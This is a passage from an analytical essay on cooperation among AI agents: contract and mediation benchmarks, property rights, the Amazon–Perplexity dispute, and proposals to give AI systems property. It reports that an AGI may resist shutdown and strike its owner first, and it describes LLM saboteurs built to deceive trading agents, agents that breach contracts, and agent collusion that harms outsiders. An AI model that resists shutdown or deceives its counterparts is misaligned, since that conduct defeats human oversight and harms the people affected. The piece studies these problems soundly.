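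The proof for contracts uses a contract under which a player who does its part collects a large payment from each of the other players. This payment has the same effect as the charge for defecting in the previous section.

This theorem is weaker than the one for a single proposer in the previous section, which ruled out inefficient equilibria. Here it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to sign and then defect. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, without predicting which mechanism will work best. In practice, the results differed widely:

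| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

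### Why the mechanisms differ in practice

The mechanisms probably differ because they require different amounts of guesswork about the other players. Once a good contract is in force, an agent does best by cooperating whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to predict their actions. Delegating to a good mediator is nearly as simple, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

In repeated games, an agent gains from cooperating only if its partner responds to that cooperation. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, so these games often could not start with mutual cooperation.

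Reputation requires an agent to judge a stranger from a written record, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving them the fuller record that the theorem needs made the results worse. In extra tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models also tended to cooperate more under reputation when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter future makes defection more attractive in theory. It seems the models had trouble using the records, and the incentives were not the main problem.

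### Selection for models that earn more

The averages above treat all six models as equally common, but people would presumably switch to the ones that earn more. *CoopEval* simulates this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which each type's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its payoff. With no mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. The simulation couldn't include reputation, because results under that mechanism don't reduce to a table of match-ups.

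This result is encouraging because the pressure that destroys cooperation in the unmodified games strengthens it once the mechanisms are in place. But the simulation changes only how common each model is, and the models never adapt. A developer could train an agent to find loopholes in other agents' contracts, and *CoopEval* leaves such agents to future work.

### Which models wrote and used contracts well

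Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Scores can exceed 1 because contracts move points between players. Claude did well in three of the games, but in the Public Goods Game its results varied widely between repeats and were lower on average than if everyone had defected. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's score rose to 0.80 after selection had removed most of the models that took advantage of it, while GPT-4o's fell to 0.37.

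Most of the proposed contracts were sound. In the Public Goods Game, 94 per cent made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, which was harder, 83 per cent of Claude's proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. The Trust Game may be harder partly because it needs a larger payment. Player 2 gains 10 by keeping the returns, so a contract has to make defecting at least 10 worse, compared with 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

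The agents usually agreed on a contract. Outside the Trust Game, at least one proposed contract won every agent's approval in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and all the agents signed the winning contract even more often. A group therefore often needs only one agent that can draft a competent contract.

Contracts did worst relative to the other mechanisms in Stag Hunt, where they were least necessary. The researchers ran this coordination game, described in the previous section, as a check. The average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen did badly under contracts even in this game, which suggests that the extra steps confuse weaker models.

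### A market with 18 agents

In *CoopEval*, one contract covers a whole game and costs nothing to arrange. A market involves thousands of separate deals, so even a small cost per deal adds up. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated such a market with 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to care only about themselves.

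Each agent can make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 for every unit of the other two goods it consumes, so it has to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, which discourages hoarding. After round 50, the researchers began adding saboteurs, simple programs that always cheat, until there were 16 of them among 34 traders.

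The table shows how much the average honest agent gained under each of eight sets of rules.

| Rules | What they add to free messaging | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party can carry out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
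| Messages only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | A public score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A court that charges a fee to file | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Trade survived under all eight conditions, including messages alone. The messages-only baseline was already strong because agents dealt with the same seven to nine neighbours throughout and could see how each had treated them before. This repeated interaction left formal mechanisms with less to add than in a one-off game.

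Overall, agents gained less with contracts than with messages alone, and the gap was widest before any saboteur arrived. As saboteurs multiplied, gains held steady with contracts but declined with messages alone, and in the last 50 rounds agents with contracts did very slightly better. Contracts offered some protection against saboteurs, but for most of the run that protection was worth less than what agents lost by using contracts.

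Most of the loss came from trades that never took place because of the transaction costs that Coase described. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone. A contract had to be worth proposing, reviewing and signing before anyone delivered anything, and it gave no benefit to honest partners who would have delivered anyway. Of the 4,817 contracts drafted, the other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Agents breached 21 per cent of the 3,330 that fell due.

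Mediation was much less burdensome. The mediator was part of the simulation's software, charged no fee and took one step to use. If both agents delegated a trade to it, it exchanged the goods as agreed, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. The mediator resembles an escrow service, which holds both sides' goods until the exchange is complete. A real mediator would have to charge fees and persuade traders to trust it, so its advantage over the alternatives would probably be smaller.

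Ng and Shen then tested mediation against saboteurs that ran on the same language model, and rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times to make them more harmful. Under the most effective instructions, the saboteurs told honest agents about real trades but added claims that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also flooded the honest agents with tempting offers that they would not honour. The honest agents' total gain fell by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but stayed positive in every round.

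They conclude that an attack can weaken mediation but not break it. The evidence is fairly thin, because they ran each condition only once. Their first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. They attribute this to the extra trading it brought, but chance alone might move the total that much. They also never tried the improved attacks on the other mechanisms, so they can't show that mediation resists those attacks better than they do. I would put more weight on the large gaps in the table, such as the one between mediation and costly sanctions, than on the order of neighbouring rows.

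### Real bargains between Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025 the company, which develops Claude, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

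The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The agents made some mistakes, including one that bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic ran the same market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

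People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. If this holds more widely, a principal's satisfaction with a contract is weak evidence of how well the agent negotiated it. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices.

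The participants were volunteers who worked together, traded with money their employer had given them and had little reason to cheat. The deals were also simple sales, which end when the goods change hands. *Project Deal* shows that agents can find partners and agree on prices with little effort, but it doesn't test whether they would keep a promise to behave in a certain way for months, as A would have to if B's principal paid A to reroute its queries.

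### Uncertain payoffs and unenforced promises

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested longer-lasting promises with newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over eleven weeks. Ingredients can spoil or become more expensive, and only the caterer sees its costs.

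The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only 3 of 9 pairings did. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, every agent knew exactly what every outcome was worth to everyone. A and B's situation would be closer to the caterer's, because B's agent knows its own losses from A's traffic and has a reason to exaggerate them.

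The researchers also gave the agents ready-made contracts with no enforcement, and a partner programmed to keep the deal as long as they did. Depending on the model and its role, agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games. The highest rate came from GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

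One would expect this from agents told to maximise their own payoff in a one-off deal. It also suggests that the good results for contracts in *CoopEval* depended on automatic payment rather than on any tendency of models to honour agreements. When the researchers told agents not to breach first, or that they would deal with the partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. The agents also earned less, so a principal who can get away with a breach has little reason to give such an instruction.

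Enforcement is easier if software can read the terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, with each agent lacking some of the chips it needed. Before moving, the agents could agree on who would supply the chips for which squares. On boards where neither could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract and in 79 per cent when software turned the agreement into code that supplied the chips automatically.

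When the agreement was written in ordinary language and another model judged at each move whether it applied, both agents finished in only 46 per cent of games. These agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but agents made fewer of the other trades they still needed. When they refused a trade, they nearly always said that the contract already provided for it. A loosely worded contract can therefore be worse than none, at least with the models in this test, which were older or smaller and always played against copies of themselves.

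These games also make it easy to check whether an agent kept to a contract, because the software records every action. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents, also records the true condition of every item, which might be known only to the seller in a real market. The later section on incomplete contracts covers actions and facts that stay hidden.

### People who are not in the game

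None of these experiments measures harm to outsiders. In *CoopEval*, a score of 1 means the players did as well as they would if they all cooperated. On a scale like this, the contract under which A and B both reroute their traffic would count as a success, even though it leaves the 1,000 ordinary users worse off.

The paper warns that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion at everyone else's expense, and its Traveler's Dilemma game illustrates this. The paper explains the game with a story about two sellers choosing prices, though the models received only numbers. In the story, "full cooperation" means that both sellers charge the highest price. Contracts raised the average score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71. With real sellers, that gain would have come from customers paying higher prices.

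## Property rights: deciding who may use, exclude and sell

Contracts depend on ownership already being settled. In the market that Ng and Shen simulated, each agent owned the goods it made, and in *CoopEval* each owned its points, so the agents had something to trade from the start. When agents share a resource, such as the database that A and B both query, somebody first has to decide who may do what with it. A property right is a recognised claim to use a resource, exclude others from it, or transfer it.

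### A bundle of rights

The rights to use a good, exclude others from it and sell it often belong to different people. A tenant may live in a flat and keep strangers out, but not sell it. Economists and lawyers therefore treat property as a bundle of rights. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out that the value of a good depends on the rights that come with it. A data subscription, for instance, is worth more to a buyer who may resell the data.

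*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) distinguishes four positions that people can hold towards a resource such as a fishery. Managing a resource means making rules about its use and improving it. Excluding means deciding who gets access. The computing examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Position | Use | Manage | Exclude | Transfer | Example from computing |
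|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | yes | no | no | no | A customer with a key to a paid database |
| Claimant | yes | yes | no | no | A wiki editor who helps to write the rules but can't keep readers out |
| Proprietor | yes | yes | yes | no | A volunteer team that decides who may join a project but can't sell it |
| Owner | yes | yes | yes | yes | A company that runs its own servers |

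An AI agent today usually has no right of its own. It exercises the right of its principal, who is often only an authorised user. The Amazon lawsuit described below is about whether an authorised user may send an agent in her place.

### Private property, common property and open access

Under private property, one person or firm may exclude everyone else. Under common property, a defined group may exclude outsiders and makes rules for its members. Under open access, no one may exclude anyone. Schlager and Ostrom complained that writers used "common-property resource" for things that belonged to a community, to the government or to no one.

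The confusion matters because the best-known argument about the commons is about open access. In Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), each herder adds cattle to a pasture because he gets the whole benefit of each one and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Nobody in the story can turn a herder away or limit his herd. Ostrom, in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, credits the economist Scott Gordon with a clear account of the same problem in fisheries, which dates from the 1950s.

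Real communities often limit their herds. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine meadows than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check compliance by counting cows. The long-lasting commons she studied tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed 22 years of evidence since Hardin's article and concluded that private, state and communal property can all work.

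The free database in the running example is close to an open-access resource. Suppose a company owns it and can charge each user whatever the service is worth to that user. If A uses it heavily, the company can collect 10 more from A's principal, but B's principal will pay 6 less and the 1,000 ordinary users will pay 10 less in total. Heavy use would therefore lose the company 6, while light use would earn it 4, so it allows only light use. The company can achieve what a thousand separate bargains could not because it loses revenue whenever heavy use makes the service worse for any user.

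Now suppose the ordinary users read for free and only the two principals pay. Heavy use then brings the company 4, light use 5 and rerouted use 8, so the company picks rerouting, which hurts the ordinary users most. A private owner takes a harm into account only if it costs the owner something. An owner who must charge everyone the same price may also set it high enough to turn away people whose use would harm nobody.

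### When ownership is worth the trouble

Enforcing property rights with fences, locks and courts costs money. Demsetz proposed that these rights develop when the gains from making people bear the effects of their decisions exceed the cost of doing so. His main example is the Montagnais, who hunted over large areas around Quebec. As long as they hunted for their own needs, one hunter's catch hardly affected other hunters. The fur trade made beavers much more valuable and hunting more intense, and private rights to hunting land appeared. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, whose research Demsetz used, had found that these rights and the commercial trade coincided in time and place.

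The peoples of the southwestern plains did not set up such rights. Demsetz's explanation, as summarised in Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, is that the animals there roamed so widely that the cost of establishing property rights would have been prohibitive.

The theory explains well when a group would gain from dividing up a resource, but not how the group decides who gets which part or why the people who lose access would agree. A resource can also be worth dividing for years before anyone has the power to do it.

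### Why rights come before bargains

In the bargain between A and B, A rerouted its queries regardless of who held the right, but who held it determined who paid whom. A's principal ends up with at least 10 a day if A may disturb B, and at most 8 if A needs permission. The right is therefore worth at least 2 a day to A's principal, and just as much to B's.

While the rule is unclear, both may therefore prefer fighting over it to bargaining. In the theorem about contracts, an agent accepted any deal that left it better off than playing the original game. When that game includes a dispute over who may do what, nobody knows how well each agent would do without a deal, or therefore which deals it would accept.

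### Property inside a computer

Programs on one computer compete for memory and processor time, as herders compete for grass. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should own these resources and trade them. They called systems that work this way "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace, and meant them to include programs that serve different owners with different aims.

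Each program in an agoric system controls its own data. Other programs must request access, which it may refuse or charge for. Processor time goes to the highest bidder, and programs pay rent for storage. On an ordinary computer, a program that takes up too much memory slows everything else down and pays nothing for it. In an agoric system it would owe more rent, and it would lose the space if it earned too little from other programs to pay. As with fences, this makes sense only if running the market uses fewer resources than it saves.

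The computer scientist Eric Baum extended ownership to the right to act. In his Hayek system from the late 1990s, simple programs work on a problem, such as stacking blocks in a given order, one step at a time. Before each step they bid for control, using money that no program can create. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its change, keeps any reward that arrives while it has control, and then sells control to the next winner.

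Suppose a finished task earns 10 and takes two steps. The program that takes the first step can work carefully, at a cost of 1, or carelessly, at no cost. Finishing the task then costs 2 after careful work and 5 after careless work. If several programs compete to buy the half-finished task, they will bid close to 8 after careful work and close to 5 after careless work. The first program therefore makes about 7 by being careful and about 5 by being careless. If the two programs instead split the reward equally, the first would make 4 by being careful and 5 by being careless, so it would choose careless work and leave the second program with the higher finishing cost.

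The resale price reflects everything that affects later rewards and nothing else, so a step that also slowed a stranger's server would fetch the same price as one that didn't.

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have since built Economy of Minds, a market for language-model agents (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*). In this market, 10 to 17 agents with different instructions bid for the chance to act at each stage of a task, and nobody assigns roles or directs the work. Agents that help complete the task earn virtual money and get more chances to act. Those that keep taking useless steps lose money, and the system may eventually remove them.

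A group of agents built on the model Llama 3.1 initially answered 15.9 per cent of a set of mathematics problems correctly. After adapting through practice problems, the group reached 57 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent on the same model. Most of the improvement therefore made up for the harm done by splitting the work among agents that weren't yet coordinated. The remaining 5-point advantage might come from extra computation, and the researchers plan to compare groups with single models on equal computing budgets. Their stronger evidence for the market is that performance generally fell when they removed parts of it, such as the auction.

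All these agents worked for the same user and had nothing of their own to protect. Economy of Minds is a way of dividing labour, and its results provide little evidence about A and B, whose principals want different things.

### A fishery for language models

GovSim, the set of 2024 simulations mentioned in the first section, is the standard test of how language models treat a commons. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch without knowing what the others will take. Afterwards, the agents see all the catches and talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish remain, the lake collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts 12 months. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

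The agents can catch 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without harming the stock. None of the 15 models tested kept its resource alive in more than 54 per cent of runs. The models did better when told to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

Restraint is hard because an agent that catches more fish keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss. If one agent catches an extra ton from a full lake, 49 tons remain instead of 50, and next month's stock is 98 tons instead of 100. The agent gains 1 ton, and its share of the loss is a fifth of 2 tons, or 0.4. If the lake is instead divided into five closed ponds that hold 20 tons each, a pond's owner who catches an extra ton loses the full 2 tons next month. Ownership removes the externality without negotiation. This works for ponds but not for the ocean, where fish swim from one plot to the next, like the animals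 on the plains.

Unequal rights to use a resource differ from ownership of it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts GovSim to a game in which four agents share a pool of $120 that can double each round. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30 a round. In another version, one agent, the "king", moves last and may take whatever the others leave.

Borah gives detailed results for six models. Five of them kept the pool alive for all 12 rounds in every equal game. Agents in this game also receive a share of whatever remains in the pool each round, so they give up less by taking less than they would in GovSim. With a king, only GPT-4o always kept the pool alive, and four of the six models never did. Across all eleven models studied, the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

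A king has the strongest right to take but no right to exclude. The other three agents can remove $90 of the $120 before the king moves, so anything it leaves for the next round may go to them, which weakens its reason to conserve. GPT-4o-mini, as king, took about 96 per cent of what was left, and the pool lasted about one round. A king can earn more by conserving if the others also hold back. Each round, the game pays an agent a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after all four have moved. If the other three take $15 each, a king that also takes $15 earns $20 a round for 12 rounds, while a king that takes everything earns $25 once.

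### The agent that could keep others out

In an earlier experiment, agents could exclude one another. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used an apple-picking game much like Harvest, from the section on contracts. A patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets, after 1,000 steps. The agents were again small networks that learned from their own rewards. They could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but chasing and aiming took time.

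An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, the agents were clumsy for about the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at picking and stripped the map of apples, until they were collecting less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. From about game 1,500 they shot one another more and more, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, mainly because fewer agents were picking at any moment.

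The researchers then let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to patrol a small area, drive the others out and harvest there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than the other agents while covering less ground. Nobody had told it to conserve, but once it could rely on finding apples there later, it benefited from leaving some unpicked.

The other eleven agents had fewer places to pick. In a separate comparison of four maps, where every agent could again use the beam, inequality was higher on maps that made it easier to keep others out. Exclusion removes one externality, the damage that pickers do to one another's future harvest, but it harms the excluded agents, and the owner has no reason to take that harm into account. A larger total harvest could in principle compensate them, but the game did not require the owner to share it.

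Calling the armed agent an owner is also a stretch, because it held its territory by force and a second armed agent could have taken it. A property right is a claim that others recognise, which takes less effort than constant patrols and lets people decide who gets what by some criterion other than strength. They might give each agent a patch of equal size, or auction the patches and divide the proceeds. Either method would leave every patch with an owner who has a reason to look after it.

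### Amazon against Perplexity

The right to exclude AI agents is now in dispute at Amazon, the largest shopping site in the United States. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon also complained of security risks. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at its advertisements.

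The customer may use her own account, and Amazon may exclude intruders. The dispute concerns whether her right to use the account includes sending an agent. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggested that it doesn't. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out another company even if users had given that company their passwords. If the company continued after a formal demand to stop, it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

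On 9 March 2026 a district judge followed this reasoning and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. Courthouse News reported that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the ban about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) recounts the court's view that the assistant is a tool and the customer "accesses" Amazon through her own computer, so Perplexity hadn't accessed anything.

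The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. On 20 September it began to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and a day later it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon argues that companies which buy on customers' behalf should work openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details.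 Meta says the assistant can use these details but not see them.

On 1 December the district judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Perplexity has escaped the ban under hacking law for now, but Amazon may still get some power to exclude through contract, a route the Ninth Circuit left open.

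If Amazon can exclude agents, Perplexity has to obtain its consent and perhaps pay for it. If Amazon can't exclude them, it has to pay Perplexity to show customers advertisements or accept the loss. The two companies are large enough to negotiate under either rule. Customers and small shops cannot easily join the negotiations, so they will probably be left with whatever the initial rule gives them.

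In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems with both rules. If any website can create a legal barrier just by announcing one, ordinary people risk breaking rules they have never read. But website operators need some power to exclude so they can fend off attacks, and he expects them to claim more than they need. He also raises the possibility that if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could sue her.

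### Blocking and charging crawlers

Most websites can't afford a lawsuit like Amazon's, so their right to exclude depends on companies such as Cloudflare, which stands between many websites and their visitors and can block programs.

Under the old informal arrangement, search engines copied pages and sent readers back, and nearly every site wanted to be copied. AI companies copy pages to train models or answer questions, and the reader may never visit the site. Sites used to find it difficult to refuse AI companies while staying in search results, because some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare says that such crawlers make up 36.6 per cent of the crawler traffic it can verify. Since 15 September 2026 it has offered separate controls for search, training and AI agents, so that a site can allow search while refusing training. Fewer than 1 per cent of sites block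 search crawlers, and 17 per cent restrict training. Many owners evidently wanted to grant the right to use their pages for search but withhold the right to train on them.

A website's refusal to allow AI training is partly a request. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explains that, for Google and Apple, the setting works through robots.txt, a public file in which a site lists what crawlers may do. A crawler can ignore this file or hide what it is, and the website then has to go back to court. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 3 December a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, a company that Reddit accuses of collecting its data for Perplexity.

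Once a site can exclude programs, it can sell them access. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a Cloudflare service for charging programs to use a page, dataset or software tool. The service has had a waiting list since July. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes another arrangement, in beta since 30 September, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher.

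These prices suit different harms. A fee per visit suits heavy querying, because each visit by a program adds to the site's costs. When a publisher loses readers to an AI-written summary, the harm grows with how often people read the summary, even if the crawler came only once. A fee per use fits that harm better, but it depends on the AI company's own reports of use.

Demsetz's theory fits this development fairly well. AI raised the value of web pages to outsiders and the damage from unlimited copying, while Cloudflare made it easier to tell one visitor from another. But easier exclusion can also keep out visitors whom many people would want to let in. Cloudflare's recommended settings block AI agents on pages with ads. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, these include the agents that consumers use to compare products. A shopper's agent then sees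 fewer offers, and the shopper may never learn which ones it missed.

### Should AI agents own property themselves?

In all these disputes, the rights belong to people or companies. Some scholars propose that sufficiently advanced AI systems should hold property in their own name. Their main argument is about safety and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans.

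1. An AGI will probably have goals that differ at least partly from those of its owner.
2. Under present law it belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AGI can't pursue its goals after being switched off, so it has reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
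3. Threats of punishment add little, because the AGI already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either. People can't credibly promise to respect it as AI grows more powerful, and whatever it gives the AGI it takes from them.
4. Trade makes both sides better off. People might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, whereas nobody would be left to enforce a treaty against mutual destruction.
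5. Over time, billions of such deals would be worth more to each side than a victory that ended them.

They conclude that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights.

Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that people will still have something to sell. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can do 100 units of research or 20 repairs, and a person can do 1 unit of research or 2 repairs. The AGI is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of research for each repair, while the person gives up only half a unit. The AGI therefore gains by hiring the person at any price between half a unit and 5 units of research per repair. The logic is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that a person can live on. It also leaves out the land and electricity that people use, which an AGI might prefer to use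 for more copies of itself.

The last premise can fail for the same reason. If trade with people is worth 5 a year to an AGI for 20 years, it expects 100 from peace and will forgo a one-time gain of 60 from seizing what they own. If people's work comes to be worth only 2 a year, peace is worth 40 and seizure becomes attractive. Even while trade is valuable, an AGI that expects people to attack may still want to attack first, so trade can make peace stable only if both sides expect peace to last.

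Ownership would also make an AGI more powerful, since it could use its earnings to buy computing power or pay people to help it, including against its former owner. Salib and Goldstein say that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even if AGIs had these rights. They see the rights as a foundation for legal duties, since punishment can deter only someone with something to lose. Whether AI-run companies could pay for the harm they cause is a question for liability law.

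In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues for giving AI systems property rights. His argument doesn't depend on human labour keeping its value. He imagines a future in which AI systems do all the work and people live off land and shares. He would give rights only to systems whose goals stay fairly constant from one situation to the next, which he thinks was not yet true of Claude Opus 4.5.

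His argument starts with the claim that secure property helps people coordinate and gives them a reason to work. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, he notes, industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. Taking everything from one group also frightens the others. For example, the other 49 states could change the constitution and divide Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, among themselves, but each would then wonder whether it was next.

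Assadi expects AI systems to reason in the same way. There will be many kinds, and newer ones will overtake older ones, so a system that is productive today can expect to live off its savings later. It therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that allows property to be taken from the unproductive, even if the first victims would be human. This works only if AI systems already depend on the same property system as people, so he wants to include them in it. He adds that if AI systems can demand wages, companies will have more reason to build systems whose goals agree with the companies' own.

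Daniel Filan, who interviews him, doubts that the comparison with Alaska holds, because Alaskans produce things and could fight back, and other Americans can imagine being in their place. AI systems that do all the work could draw a line between themselves and people who contribute nothing. Assadi replies that today's weaker AI systems will later fall on the humans' side of that line. Filan points out that developers may be able to upgrade an AI system in ways they can't upgrade a person, in which case it needn't fear becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, for instance as digital copies of their brains.

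History partly supports Filan's doubt. British settlers in Tasmania took the land of the Aboriginal inhabitants and kept strict property rights among themselves. The settlers saw themselves as different from the people they dispossessed, and didn't conclude that their own property would be taken next. AI systems would probably find it at least as easy to tell people from machines. They might also tax human wealth a little more each year instead of confiscating it, which would alarm other owners much less.

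### Boundaries

Both proposals assume that everyone can tell what counts as taking something from someone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe this without starting from law, in a series of essays on "boundaries" begun in 2022. Boundaries such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders separate a thing from its surroundings and give it some control over what crosses.

Let $V_t$ be the state of the inside at time $t$, $B_t$ the state of the boundary and $E_t$ the state of the environment. In simplified form, a boundary is intact against outside interference if

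$$I(V_{t+1};E_t\mid V_t,B_t)\approx 0,$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing helps to predict another once the things after the bar are known. Anyone who knows the present state of the inside and the boundary can then learn almost nothing more about the inside's next state by looking at the environment. Outside events affect the inside only by way of the boundary. Critch has a matching condition for influence in the other direction.

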